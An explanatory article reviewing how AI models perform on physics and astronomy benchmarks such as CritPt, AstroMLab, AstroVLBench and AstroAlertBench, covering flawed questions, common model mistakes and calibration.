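Tools probably also helped. The published score comes from *CritPt Benchmark*, a results page by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company that does not run models as agents on the original CritPt. Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol with tools enabled in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro no tools, and its score still tripled, from 17.7% to 54.6%.

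The remaining explanations are that the official answers contain many mistakes, the grading server rejects many correct answers, or the auditors were too generous. Each challenge was handled by one auditor, who could use AI for help but took responsibility for checking the results. An auditor who relied on a model to solve a challenge could have made the same mistake as the model being tested.

A second audit, however, reached a similar result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes CritPt-Corrected, a version of the benchmark in which experts corrected 31 problem statements. Fable 5.1 averaged 88.4% on it over 16 attempts, as Ansari and colleagues report. Anthropic has an interest in high scores for its own model. It also used a different grader and different corrections, so the close agreement between 87.5% and 88.4% is partly coincidence.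 But two separate groups of experts both found many defective questions and found that a leading model could solve most of the challenges.

CritPt's makers have since revised the benchmark too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the makers and other physicists reviewed all 70 challenges for CritPt v2 to correct errors, typos and incomplete statements. They also made the grading more robust, and Artificial Analysis regraded every model in November 2026. The revision addresses both kinds of fault that the auditors described, though it isn't a direct reply to the audit.

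Seven leading models each solved the same 30 of the 70 revised challenges in all five attempts, so each must have scored at least 43% on CritPt v2. The highest score on the original is 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the difference is again due to tools, because models can run code in CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis now uses only the other 40 challenges, which are harder, in its main index of model ability.

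Scores on the original CritPt also suggest that the test itself had a ceiling. They rose quickly at first, from the 9.1% that The Decoder reported for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to 32% for GPT-5.6-Sol, then almost stopped rising. Sous (2026) notes in *Is Physics Dead?* that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, did no better. Sous co-wrote the audit and so is not neutral, but GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on new problems.

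*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a collection of problems by the theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues that appears to be TheoPhysEval. Leading models could solve about 60% of the problems in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% by the time the collection was complete. Chandra and colleagues give 98% for GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because they count attempts differently. Either figure is good evidence that the best models can do research-level calculations.

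Humanity's Last Exam has also needed corrections outside physics. Ansari and colleagues cite a check by the research organisation FutureHouse that found wrong reference answers in chemistry and biology. They also cite a wider verification project in which scores rose substantially after experts corrected the questions. The exam's makers have released HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis describes as a cleaned and refined set of 1,000 questions.

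### What the best models still get wrong

On the corrected sets, GPT-5.6-Sol solved at least 90% of the questions in one or more of four attempts. Single attempts failed about one time in eight on CritPt and one in five on Humanity's Last Exam.

Weaker models are much further from mastering these problems. On the corrected CritPt, the open model Kimi K3 scored 67%, the faster GLM-5.3-Flash 40%, and the mid-sized Qwen3.8-27B, which had no tools, 28%. The corrected set therefore still separates models, though the best have little room left to improve on it.

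Ansari and colleagues also examined the 45 of 462 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol got right at most once in four attempts. Nineteen were from Humanity's Last Exam. In many cases the model did most of the physics correctly and then made one of three kinds of mistake.

The model sometimes answered a slightly different question from the one asked. One problem asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams of particle interactions. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192. But it then added their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, and got about 0.09. Physicists normally divide by symmetry factors, so the model may have followed the usual procedure instead of the instructions. In a problem about the interference of sodium light, it used a wavelength that the question had explicitly excluded.

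It also missed special cases. A CMT-Benchmark question describes electrons that can hop between the sites of a crystal and includes a claim that the material is a superconductor. The question allows the hopping strength to be zero. Electrons can still form pairs in that case, but they can't move, so the material can't superconduct. All four attempts overlooked this and accepted the claim. In a CritPt challenge, the model ignored the complex phase of some parameters, and one attempt explicitly assumed the parameters were real numbers. The missing terms could change the sign of the result.

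The third mistake was to use a correct result where it didn't apply. When a projectile explodes in mid-air, the centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path. All four attempts applied this rule to the fragments' landing points. But the fragments can land at different times, so their landing points don't show where they all were at any one moment. In another problem, three attempts copied a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity.

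The last two kinds of mistake are likely to matter more in research, where no question lists the conditions to check.

### From set problems to open ones

A model that can solve set problems may still be unable to solve open ones. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to agents based on GPT models. Similar agents had succeeded with open conjectures in mathematics, but the physics agents made much less progress and did not fully solve any of the problems. Sous writes that in longer research projects, models lose direction, make inconsistent choices, forget earlier results and often struggle to find a useful next step.

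This account is useful but weak evidence, because Ansari and colleagues mention the attempt in their conclusion without naming the problems, so nobody can judge how hard they were or repeat the test with a newer model. Models have also contributed to new physics when people guided them or checked their work. The audit cites, for example, *Solving an open problem in theoretical physics using AI-assisted discovery*, by Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026).

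On October 26, six weeks after Sous's essay, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory. In its pure form, this theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. The computer-checked proof shows that the theory is well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time).

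A committee of five outside experts (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) accepted the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. The proof settles half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

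The Yang–Mills proof shows that AI can settle at least some major open questions from theoretical physics, so the failures that Ansari and colleagues report do not establish a general limit. But the proof fits their observation that agents do better in mathematics, because whether the theory exists is a precise mathematical question and a computer can check every step of a proof. The audit also counts OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, as mathematics.

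Many open problems in physics are less clearly defined. Sous gives the example of the fractional quantum Hall effect, which Robert Laughlin set out to explain in 1983. A direct calculation would have required tracking a vast number of strongly interacting electrons, which no computer can do. Laughlin instead guessed a formula for their collective state that had the right symmetry and behaved correctly in limiting cases. The guess was right and earned him a Nobel Prize. His main achievement was finding a simplified description that kept the important physics, whereas the questions in these six sets usually give the model such a description at the start.

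## What do the astronomy question sets cover?

Astronomy question sets contain only slightly more measured data than physics sets, even though astronomy depends on observation. The largest set tests knowledge of the contents of review articles, and another has questions about figures from published papers. Only a few olympiad problems require a model to work through a table of measurements.

### Multiple-choice questions from review articles

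*AstroMLab 1* (Ting, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,425 multiple-choice questions based on 885 articles published between 1963 and 2023 in the *Annual Review of Astronomy and Astrophysics*. The journal invites leading researchers to summarise their subfields, so its articles are a good record of what astronomers agree on.

Writing thousands of doctoral-level questions by hand would have cost too much, so Ting and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read a whole article at once. It wrote five questions per article, each with four options, an explanation and the passages that supported the answer. The researchers told the model to write questions that made sense without the article and to keep the options similar in length, because it tended to make the correct one the longest.

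One question is why luminous quasars become rarer beyond redshift 5, or roughly the first billion years after the Big Bang. Quasars are the very bright centres of galaxies where a giant black hole is pulling in gas. The options are a lower rate of star formation, neutral hydrogen that hides the light, a shortage of the "seeds" from which giant black holes grow, and an increase in heavy elements. The reference answer is the shortage of seeds.

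Gemini's explanation for this answer is muddled. In it, conditions for forming seeds get worse as the universe ages, but higher redshifts correspond to earlier times, so quasars were becoming more common over time. The reference answer can still be right.

Human experts checked only a subset of the questions and found the quality adequate. A researcher also reviewed dozens of questions that the best model got wrong, and most seemed sound. Ting and colleagues still treat their scores as lower limits, because some questions are vague and some answers from old reviews are out of date. For instance, a 2010 review could easily contain a count of GJ 581's planets that is wrong today.

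In mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the top score, 85.0%. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B scored 80.6% and GPT-4o 80.4%.

Ting and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the questions by the ability they test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89% on advanced topics but only 78% on "analytical and reasoning skills", where most other models also did badly. Nearly all the scores in this category are multiples of 1/72, so it probably contains only about 72 questions, less than 2% of the set.

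Contamination is hard to define for a test of knowledge, since a model is supposed to have learned the facts. Ting and colleagues checked whether models did worse on questions from reviews published after their training data ended. GPT-4 did no worse, so it probably hadn't just memorised the reviews. But it could have been trained on the research papers those reviews summarise.

### Do models know when they are wrong?

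A model that is right 85% of the time is more useful if it can indicate which answers are doubtful. So Ting and colleagues asked models to give a probability for each of the four options and treated the highest as the model's confidence. They sorted the answers by confidence into six bins, from 40% to 100%, and calculated the share of correct answers in each. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

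The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.98 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for GPT-4o, but only 0.06 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the small model Llama 3 8B it was −0.46, so it tended to be wrong more often when it was more confident.

A correlation near 1 means that accuracy rises steadily with confidence, but the two can still differ widely. A model that was right 50%, 55% and 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, 80% and 90% would have a perfect correlation but be badly overconfident. Ting and colleagues also measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which was 9 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most models were slightly underconfident. These results concern confidence in remembered facts and may not carry over to the error bar on a new measurement.

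### The newest scores

The most recent AstroMLab scores are in the revised version of *AstroMLab 4* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2025), which compares 119 models released up to late 2025. De Haan and colleagues first used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to remove questions that nobody could answer without the source article, such as those about one study's numerical results. This left 3,846 of the 4,425 questions.

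Gemini 3 Flash came first with 90.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 89.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 and AstroSage 70B, which the AstroMLab team trained for astronomy, both scored 89.0%. With this many questions, each score has a statistical error of about half a point, so the differences among the last three models are too small to rank them.

The cleaned set is a little easier than the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 86.4% on it, so the best score rose by only about four points in a year and a half. The benchmark is close to saturation, and some of the answers still marked wrong may reflect faults in the questions, as in the physics sets. *AstroMLab 5* is a collection of summaries and concepts from 400,000 papers. *MAASAI* (2026), a paper on agents for astronomical data analysis, cites it.

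### What can four options show?

A high score shows that a model can recognise the accepted answers to questions from across astronomy. This ability is useful for searching or summarising the literature. Ting and colleagues compare their question set to the general exams that American doctoral students take before starting independent research, and call this kind of knowledge necessary but not sufficient for research.

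A high score on this benchmark may not even be necessary for doing research. According to de Haan and colleagues, professional astronomers score about 67%, while GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, scores 73%. The astronomers can still do research, presumably because they know their own subfield well and can look up the rest.

The multiple-choice format also gives away part of the answer, because the quasar question lists the correct explanation among its options. An astronomer who noticed the shortage of early quasars would first have to check that the survey hadn't missed some, and then think of possible explanations. As in GPQA's question about quantum bits, general knowledge can also rule out options. Stars produce heavy elements over time, so the early universe had less of them, which rules out the fourth option.

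De Haan and colleagues found that letting models reason at length before answering did not improve most scores. They think this is because the questions mainly test recall.

### Questions about published figures

*AstroMMBench* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It has 621 questions, each with an image and four answer options. The questions cover six subfields: galaxies, cosmology, planets, high-energy astrophysics, instruments and methods, and the Sun and stars.

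Shi and colleagues started with 3,592 astrophysics papers posted online between January and July 2024. They extracted 19,299 images, along with their captions and the passages that discussed them. One model cleaned up the text, and another wrote a question about each image.

To find questions that didn't require the image, Shi and colleagues gave each question five times to each of five text-only models. They removed any question that at least two models answered correctly at least three times, which eliminated half of the questions. The text-only models had at most 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so larger ones might answer some of the remaining questions without the image.

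Fifteen experts then reviewed 1,800 of the 9,677 remaining questions and kept 621 of them, about a third. They checked that each question matched its image, had exactly one correct answer and required knowledge of astronomy. This rejection rate is a reason to be cautious about AstroMLab, whose questions were also generated by a model, because experts did not review most of them. The comparison is rough, though, because questions about images can be flawed in more ways.

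The open model Ovis2-34B scored highest, at 70.5%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 69.1%. The 25 models averaged 67% on instruments and methods but only 54% on cosmology. Shi and colleagues also describe high-energy astrophysics as particularly difficult, but the models averaged 60% on it, slightly more than on planets or galaxies.

The images come from finished papers, so someone has already selected the data, chosen the axes and perhaps drawn a fitted curve. A model that reads such a figure starts near the end of the process of turning observations into a published claim. Tests that use images, spectra and light curves of individual objects start earlier in that process.

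### Gold medals at the international olympiad

In *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad*, Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested five models on the 49 theory problems and eight data-analysis problems from the 2022 to 2025 International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics. The problems require full written solutions. The olympiad is a yearly competition for school students, with separate exams in theory, data analysis and observation.

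The benchmark leaves out the observing exam, which is worth a quarter of the marks, because students have to use telescopes and star charts and look at the real sky. A language model cannot do this without a body or equipment.

Each model tried each problem once. Two former contestants who had since led national teams graded every solution independently, using the official marking schemes, and then settled their disagreements. They made some allowances for the format, such as accepting a description of a plot in words when a model's plotting code didn't run.

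| Model | Theory | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.2% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 75.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 77.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6% | 47.9% |

The olympiad gives gold medals to students whose total score is above 160% of the median. Pinheiro and colleagues applied this rule to each exam separately. On the theory exams, every model earned gold every year, except Claude Sonnet 4, which got silver in 2023. On the data analysis exams, only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned gold in all four years, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored below the median student in 2024 and 2025.

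Gold can require a low score. The median student got only 20% in theory in 2025, so 31% was enough for gold. GPT-5's rankings are more impressive, since it scored higher than every student in theory in three of the four years and was always in the top ten in data analysis.

On the theory problems, the models lost the most marks through conceptual mistakes and errors in geometry. All five scored lower on problems about positions and angles on the sky (averaging between 52% and 79%) than on other physics and mathematics (between 70% and 91%). GPT-5 sometimes wrote equations that break the basic rules of geometry on a sphere. The models also confused the tropical year, which follows the seasons, with the sidereal year, which is measured against the stars and is about 20 minutes longer.

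In data analysis, the two best models lost the most marks by misreading plots and images, though Gemini 2.5 Pro lost just as many to calculation errors. The other three models had the most trouble drawing plots. Many of these problems require a long series of calculations from a table, which makes errors more likely. An agent could run a program to do the arithmetic.

The 2025 exams took place after the training data of all five models ended, so the models could not have seen the problems. Pinheiro and colleagues say that the 2025 scores are close to the four-year averages and that contamination therefore had little effect. The scores are roughly close to the averages on the theory problems, but all five models scored below their averages in data analysis. GPT-5 got 72% in data analysis, compared with at least 90% in each earlier year. Contamination could explain the lower scores, but so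 could one unusually hard problem, since there are only two data analysis problems a year.

The data-analysis problems are the closest of these questions to research because they use real light curves, spectra and star catalogues. But the examiners have already found a data set that contains an answer, and their marking scheme sets out the steps for reaching it. In a problem about GJ 581, they might supply a table of velocities and ask for a planet's period, already assuming that the signal comes from a planet.

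### Do specialised models do better?

Astronomers have tried to improve open models by training them further on astronomy papers, but the first attempts often made the models worse. *AstroMLab 2* (Pan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested the AstroLLaMA models, which are specialised versions of Meta's Llama. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 41% on the AstroMLab questions, compared with 50% for the original Llama.

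A specialised version with 70 billion parameters also did worse than the original when it had to answer in conversation, scoring 65% against 71%. Pan and colleagues then tested it before its conversation training, by checking which of the letters A to D it assigned the highest probability as the next token. On this test it scored 76%, against 74% for the original. It had learned some astronomy, but the conversation training had made it worse at answering questions. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the roughly 30,000 training conversations, only a third of which were about astronomy.

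*AstroMLab 3* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2024) describes AstroSage 8B, a model trained on far more data, including 8.8 million questions and answers generated from astronomy papers. The model scored 80.9%, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o. Its training data excluded the *Annual Review* articles on which the benchmark is based, but included many of the research papers that such articles summarise and millions of short questions about them, so the benchmark suited it well.

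In September 2026, *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues) tested specialised astronomy models on open-ended questions. Lama and colleagues collected 300 questions from the US astronomy olympiad between 2017 and 2026, of which 204 use only text. GPT-5 graded each answer, giving a full mark, half a mark or nothing.

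One question imagines an "atom" in which gravity alone holds an electron to a neutron. If the electron's orbital angular momentum is ħ, the reduced Planck constant, how big is the orbit? The angular momentum is mvr = ħ, where m is the electron's mass, v its speed and r the radius. Gravity must supply the force that keeps the electron in orbit, so mv²/r = GMm/r², where M is the neutron's mass. Eliminating v gives

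r = ħ²/(GMm²),

or about 1.2 × 10²⁹ metres, more than a hundred times the width of the observable universe. The physics is simple, but the model has to set up the equations itself and gets no options to choose from.

On the text-only questions, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68%. The table compares five open models on these questions and on the multiple-choice questions used by de Haan and colleagues.

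| Model | AstroMLab, multiple choice | US olympiad, written answers |
|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 70B (specialised) | 89.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.0% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.5% | 26.0% |
| AstroSage 8B (specialised) | 81.9% | 10.0% |

AstroSage 70B scores 3 points higher than GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on multiple choice but 32 points lower on written answers. A high AstroMLab score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can solve astronomy problems.

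Specialisation may still have helped a little. AstroSage 70B, a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B, scores 7 points higher than that model on the written answers, although with only 204 questions the gap could be partly chance. AstroSage 8B's 8-point lead over its own starting point, Llama 3.1 8B, is misleading. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 2%, half as much as a much smaller Llama trained to follow instructions, so it probably failed mainly because it lacked such training. The older Llama 3 8B, which had that training, scored 12% and beat AstroSage 8B.

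Scores also depend on the grader. GPT-OSS 20B and AstroSage 70B tied at 33% when GPT-5 graded the answers. When Lama and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade five of the models, GPT-OSS 20B rose to 49% and AstroSage 70B only to 36%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B remained well ahead under both graders. No human experts checked the grades.

Specialised training may still be useful for solving problems despite these results. AstroSage is built on a Llama model from 2024, and Lama and colleagues point out that their comparison included no specialised version of any of the strongest current models. They plan to test specialised versions of newer open models, which would separate the effect of the astronomy training from the weakness of the base model.

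## Can models interpret telescope images, light curves and spectra?

AstroMMBench tests models on figures from papers. AstroVLBench, which Ren and colleagues published in April 2026, tests whether vision-language models can identify a single object from its image, light curve or spectrum. The six models tested, mostly from late 2025, did well on some kinds of data and no better than guessing on others.

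### One subject, five kinds of observation

All five tasks centre on active galactic nuclei (AGN), of which quasars are the most luminous. Hot gas near an AGN's central black hole emits visible light, and the surrounding dust emits infrared. Some AGN also have jets that emit radio waves, and the brightness of AGN varies irregularly. Ren and colleagues could therefore change the kind of observation while keeping the subject the same. If a model identifies an AGN in an image but not in a spectrum, the failure presumably comes from difficulty interpreting the spectrum rather than a lack of knowledge about AGN. This control is only partial, because the tasks also require more specific knowledge, such as how astronomers classify radio jets.

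The tasks are as follows:

- Optical images (557 galaxies). Does the galaxy have a quasar at its centre?
- Radio maps (833 galaxies). Is the radio emission brightest near the core (type I) or at the outer edges (type II)? The model sees each galaxy in a sharp map from one survey and a blurrier map from another.
- Brightness by wavelength (168 objects). A plot runs from visible light to the mid-infrared. Is this an inactive galaxy, an AGN in plain view (type 1) or an AGN hidden by dust (type 2)?
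- Light curves (142 objects). Is this an AGN, an exploding white dwarf, a star torn apart by a black hole, an RR Lyrae star, which pulses in a day or less, or a Mira star, which pulses over months?
- Spectra (700 objects). Does the spectrum contain two particular hydrogen lines, Hα and Hβ? Are the lines broad, which indicates fast-moving gas near a black hole? Which of four classes do the line ratios indicate?

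The line-ratio question uses a standard diagram that plots the strength of a nitrogen line relative to Hα against the strength of an oxygen line relative to Hβ. If both ratios are low, young stars are probably lighting up the gas. If both are high, the galaxy is a "Seyfert", powered by an AGN. A galaxy with a high nitrogen ratio and a low oxygen ratio is a "LINER", and one with values between those of star-forming galaxies and AGN is a "composite".

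Ren and colleagues count over 4,100 instances, but these cover about 2,400 different objects because the total includes every radio galaxy twice and most spectra two or three times.

The table shows each model's accuracy. The first column of numbers shows the score of a program that always gives the most common answer.

| Task | Most common answer | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok-4 | Intern-S1-Pro | Qwen3-235B |
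|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical images | 53.9% | 74.5% | 65.2% | 46.1% | 63.6% | 58.2% | 46.1% |
| Radio, sharp | 52.3% | 84.6% | 66.1% | 47.2% | 70.5% | 65.1% | 52.3% |
| Radio, blurred | 52.3% | 55.3% | 50.1% | 46.6% | 49.7% | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| Brightness by wavelength | 50.0% | 57.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% | 32.1% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| Light curves | 21.1% | 61.3% | 38.7% | 21.1% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 21.1% |
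| Spectra: both lines present? | 71.4% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 82.0% | 75.4% | 66.4% | 28.6% |
| Spectra: broad lines? | 80.0% | 87.4% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 50.0% | 80.2% | 80.0% |
| Spectra: line ratios | about 25% | 55.8% | 44.5% | 27.8% | 23.8% | 26.0% | 24.8% |

Some models hardly used the data. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 classified every galaxy in the optical images as inactive and every light curve as an AGN. Yet Ren and colleagues note that models like these score about 85% on AstroMLab's questions.

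Gemini 3 Pro did best on most tasks, but even its scores can be misleadingly high. On the plots of brightness by wavelength, it recognised 96% of the inactive galaxies but only 9% of the type 1 AGN. GPT-5.2 recognised none of the type 1 AGN.

On the spectra, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% on the first question but failed the second and third, with 81% and 28%. The 81% is a failure because 400 of the 500 spectra in that question have no broad lines, so always answering "no" scores 80%. Claude found at most three of the 100 that do, while Gemini 3 Pro found 42 with few false alarms. On the line ratios, Gemini recognised 96% of star-forming galaxies and 66% of Seyferts, but only about 30% of the other two classes.

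To classify by line ratios, a model has to estimate the strengths of four lines from a plot, whereas the first question only requires it to find two peaks. Ren and colleagues may have made the classification harder by smoothing the spectra, which reduces noise but also lowers and widens narrow lines. The nitrogen line is very close to Hα, so widening can make the two overlap.

Image resolution may also limit accuracy. On the radio maps, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 85% to 55% when given the same galaxies from the blurrier survey, and no model did better. The blurred maps may not show where the emission is brightest.

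### Physical explanations and visual descriptions

To find out why models fail, Ren and colleagues varied the instructions for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One prompt only named the classes, another explained the physics behind them, and a third described what each class looks like.

On the optical images, Gemini 3 Pro did best with the physical explanation, scoring 74.5%, compared with 69.7% with the visual description and 64.1% with neither. The explanation made almost no difference to GPT-5.2, and Claude stayed close to 50% with every prompt. But on the light curves, all three models did best with the visual description. Gemini scored 65.5% with it and 61.3% with the physical explanation, GPT-5.2 scored 43.7% and 35.9%, and Claude scored 42.3% and 30.3%.

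The RR Lyrae stars explain much of this difference. These stars repeatedly brighten quickly and fade slowly, with each cycle lasting up to about a day. Sky surveys observe them too rarely to follow the cycle, so the measurements fall at unrelated points in it and the plot looks like random scatter. With the physical prompt, which described the light curve as "strictly periodic, sawtooth-like", GPT-5.2 and Claude recognised none of the 30 RR Lyrae stars, and Gemini recognised 33%. With the visual description, which mentioned the scatter and its cause, GPT-5.2 recognised 97%, Claude 53% and Gemini 90%.

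The physical prompt described the star correctly but was misleading about the data. An astronomer who knows how often the survey observes could work out what the plot should look like, but the models mostly didn't.

The description also caused new errors. GPT-5.2 correctly classified 29 more RR Lyrae stars but only 11 more objects overall, because it misclassified many Miras and AGN as RR Lyrae. The two prompts also aren't fully comparable, because the visual description included facts that the other prompt lacked, such as the second bump in an exploding white dwarf's red light 20 to 30 days after the peak.

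### Plots against tables

Ren and colleagues also gave the same three models the light curves as tables of numbers instead of plots. As a control, they shuffled the times in the tables.

| Model | Plot | Table | Table, times shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | 74.6% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.9% | 49.3% | 41.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.3% | 52.8% | 40.1% |

The tables improved accuracy by 13 points for two of the models and by 23 for Claude. With a plot, the model has to read each value from the position of a dot, among dots from six colour bands, while a table gives the values directly. Shuffling the times removed roughly half of the gain, so the models were using the sequence of measurements, but probably also simpler features such as the range of brightness.

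Tables did not always help. In the task on brightness by wavelength, Gemini and Claude scored 6 and 10 points higher with plots, while GPT-5.2 scored 20 points higher with tables. The overall shape of the curve matters more in this task, and a plot shows it directly.

But this second result is doubtful, because the scores with plots don't match the main results. GPT-5.2 scored 54% on these plots in the main test and 38% in the experiment, and Claude scored 54% and 35%. The mismatch is even larger in another experiment, on whether labelled example images help, where Claude's starting score for finding the two hydrogen lines was 40%, compared with 82% in the main test. These two models' scores are therefore less precise than reported. The advantage of tables for light curves is more secure, since the scores with tables are at least 10 points higher than either set of scores with plots.

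### Right answers with wrong reasons

The models had to give a short reason with every answer. An astronomer checked 200 correct answers about spectra and found that, on average across the models, 26% came with invalid reasoning. The rate ranged from 14% for Gemini 3 Pro to 34% for Grok-4. The individual rates are rough because each is based on only about 33 answers.

In one case, the model had to say whether a quasar's spectrum contained both Hα and Hβ. The quasar is so distant that the expansion of the universe has stretched its light by a factor of 3.25 (a redshift of 2.25). Its spectrum has peaks near 3,950 and 5,000 ångströms, a unit equal to a tenth of a nanometre. These are ultraviolet lines of hydrogen and carbon, which normally lie at 1,216 and 1,549 ångströms:

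1,216 × 3.25 ≈ 3,950 and 1,549 × 3.25 ≈ 5,030.

The correct answer is no, because the same stretching moves Hα from its normal 6,563 ångströms to about 21,300, which is well into the infrared and past the end of the spectrum.

Gemini 3 Pro reasoned this way and identified both ultraviolet lines, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. GPT-5.2 and Intern-S1-Pro also answered no, but only because they couldn't find Hα after mistaking the peak near 5,000 ångströms for Hβ, which normally lies at 4,861. Their reading implies a redshift of about 0.03, which would put this very distant quasar fairly close to us. All three answers get the same credit under yes-or-no scoring.

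The audit gives less evidence of how the models reached their answers. They had to state each answer before the reason, so they could have chosen an answer and then justified it. Good reasons can also be misleading. On each of the three questions, Qwen3 gave the same answer for nearly every spectrum, yet the astronomer accepted the reasoning behind about three quarters of its correct answers.

### Galaxy Zoo, PLAsTiCC and specialised classifiers

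Astronomers' much older way of automating such work is to train a separate program for each kind of data. Rehemtulla, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Vision Models for the Classification of Alerts*, note that machine learning has been part of sky surveys for more than a decade. Galaxy Zoo and PLAsTiCC are typical examples. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort galaxies by shape, and researchers train image classifiers on their answers. A 2022 catalogue combined volunteers' answers with deep learning to describe 314,000 galaxies. PLAsTiCC was a challenge to classify simulated light curves like those expected from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile.

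Ren and colleagues took their light curves from PLAsTiCC, a simulated dataset. It imitates the survey's noise and gaps, but it contains only the kinds of variation its creators included. AstroVLBench also uses only 22 to 30 objects per class.

Specialised programs generally do better than the vision-language models. Ren and colleagues cite a score of 91% for specialised programs on radio maps, compared with 85% for Gemini 3 Pro. On classifying light curves, they cite 94% to 100%, compared with 61% for vision-language models working from plots and 75% from tables. On brightness at different wavelengths, they cite over 98%, compared with 58%.

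These comparisons are loose because the specialised programs learned from many labelled examples, while the vision-language models had only a prompt. The tasks also differed: the program that scored 98% separated stars, quasars and two kinds of galaxy, which may be easier than telling a hidden AGN from an inactive galaxy. Still, a specialised program is currently the better choice for an astronomer who has enough labelled data for one of these tasks. A general model is more attractive when labelled examples are scarce or the astronomer wants an explanation.

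### Real alerts

Most of AstroVLBench uses objects that astronomers have already studied closely. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on the first sign of an object. It uses 1,500 real alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey of the northern sky that issues an alert when a new image differs from an older one.

For each alert, the model receives three images, each 63 pixels wide: the new one, the old one and the difference between them. It also receives 19 measurements, such as how often the telescope has covered that position and how often it detected something there. The options are supernova, active galactic nucleus (AGN), variable star, asteroid and false alarm, with 300 alerts of each.

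Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that one alert came from a passing asteroid. The new image showed a bright point where the older image showed nothing, and the survey had detected something at that position only once in 1,489 observations. A variable star or an AGN would normally have been visible before, and a supernova would usually have a galaxy around it.

Chen and colleagues scored several abilities separately. Each model first had to copy or decode six of the measurements, which all the models did perfectly. It then wrote a scientific rationale, rated that rationale from 0 to 5, and chose a class. To assess what they call honesty, Chen and colleagues checked whether these ratings matched the model's accuracy.

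Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest accuracy, 60.6%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 51.1% and the open model Kimi K2.5 with 49.3%. Random guessing would score 20%. Letting the models reason at length before answering added 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7 for GPT-5.4. But no model recognised more than 8% of the AGN. Claude Opus 4.7 misclassified 274 of the 300 AGN as variable stars, though it averaged 74% on the other four classes.

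The benchmark itself may explain this failure. Its reference answers come from ALeRCE, a service that sorts alerts with a machine-learning program, so the benchmark measures agreement with that program rather than with spectra or later observations. Five astronomers who classified 15 of the alerts agreed with the reference answer only 31% of the time, counting "don't know" as wrong. The best astronomer agreed on 47%, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 53%. Fifteen alerts are too few to show that a model beats astronomers, but the low human scores suggest that either the images and measurements don't contain enough information or some of the labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues recommend adding light curves to help identify AGN.

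### Can a model tell which answers are doubtful?

On AstroMLab's questions, some models' confidence was a good guide to which answers were right. Models' ratings of their own reasoning in AstroAlertBench were less useful. The more accurate models rated themselves lower, and each model's ratings correlated only weakly, if at all, with whether its answers were correct. The strongest correlation was 0.25, for Claude Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, the model was more accurate but the correlation dropped to 0.05.

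Chen and colleagues also had some models reconsider 35 alerts on which their self-ratings were low. Each model saw its first answer but was not told whether it was right. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning improved from 51% to 80% correct without changing any right answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.4 corrected six answers but changed three from right to wrong. None of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers switched between right and wrong, but it rated its reasoning more highly.

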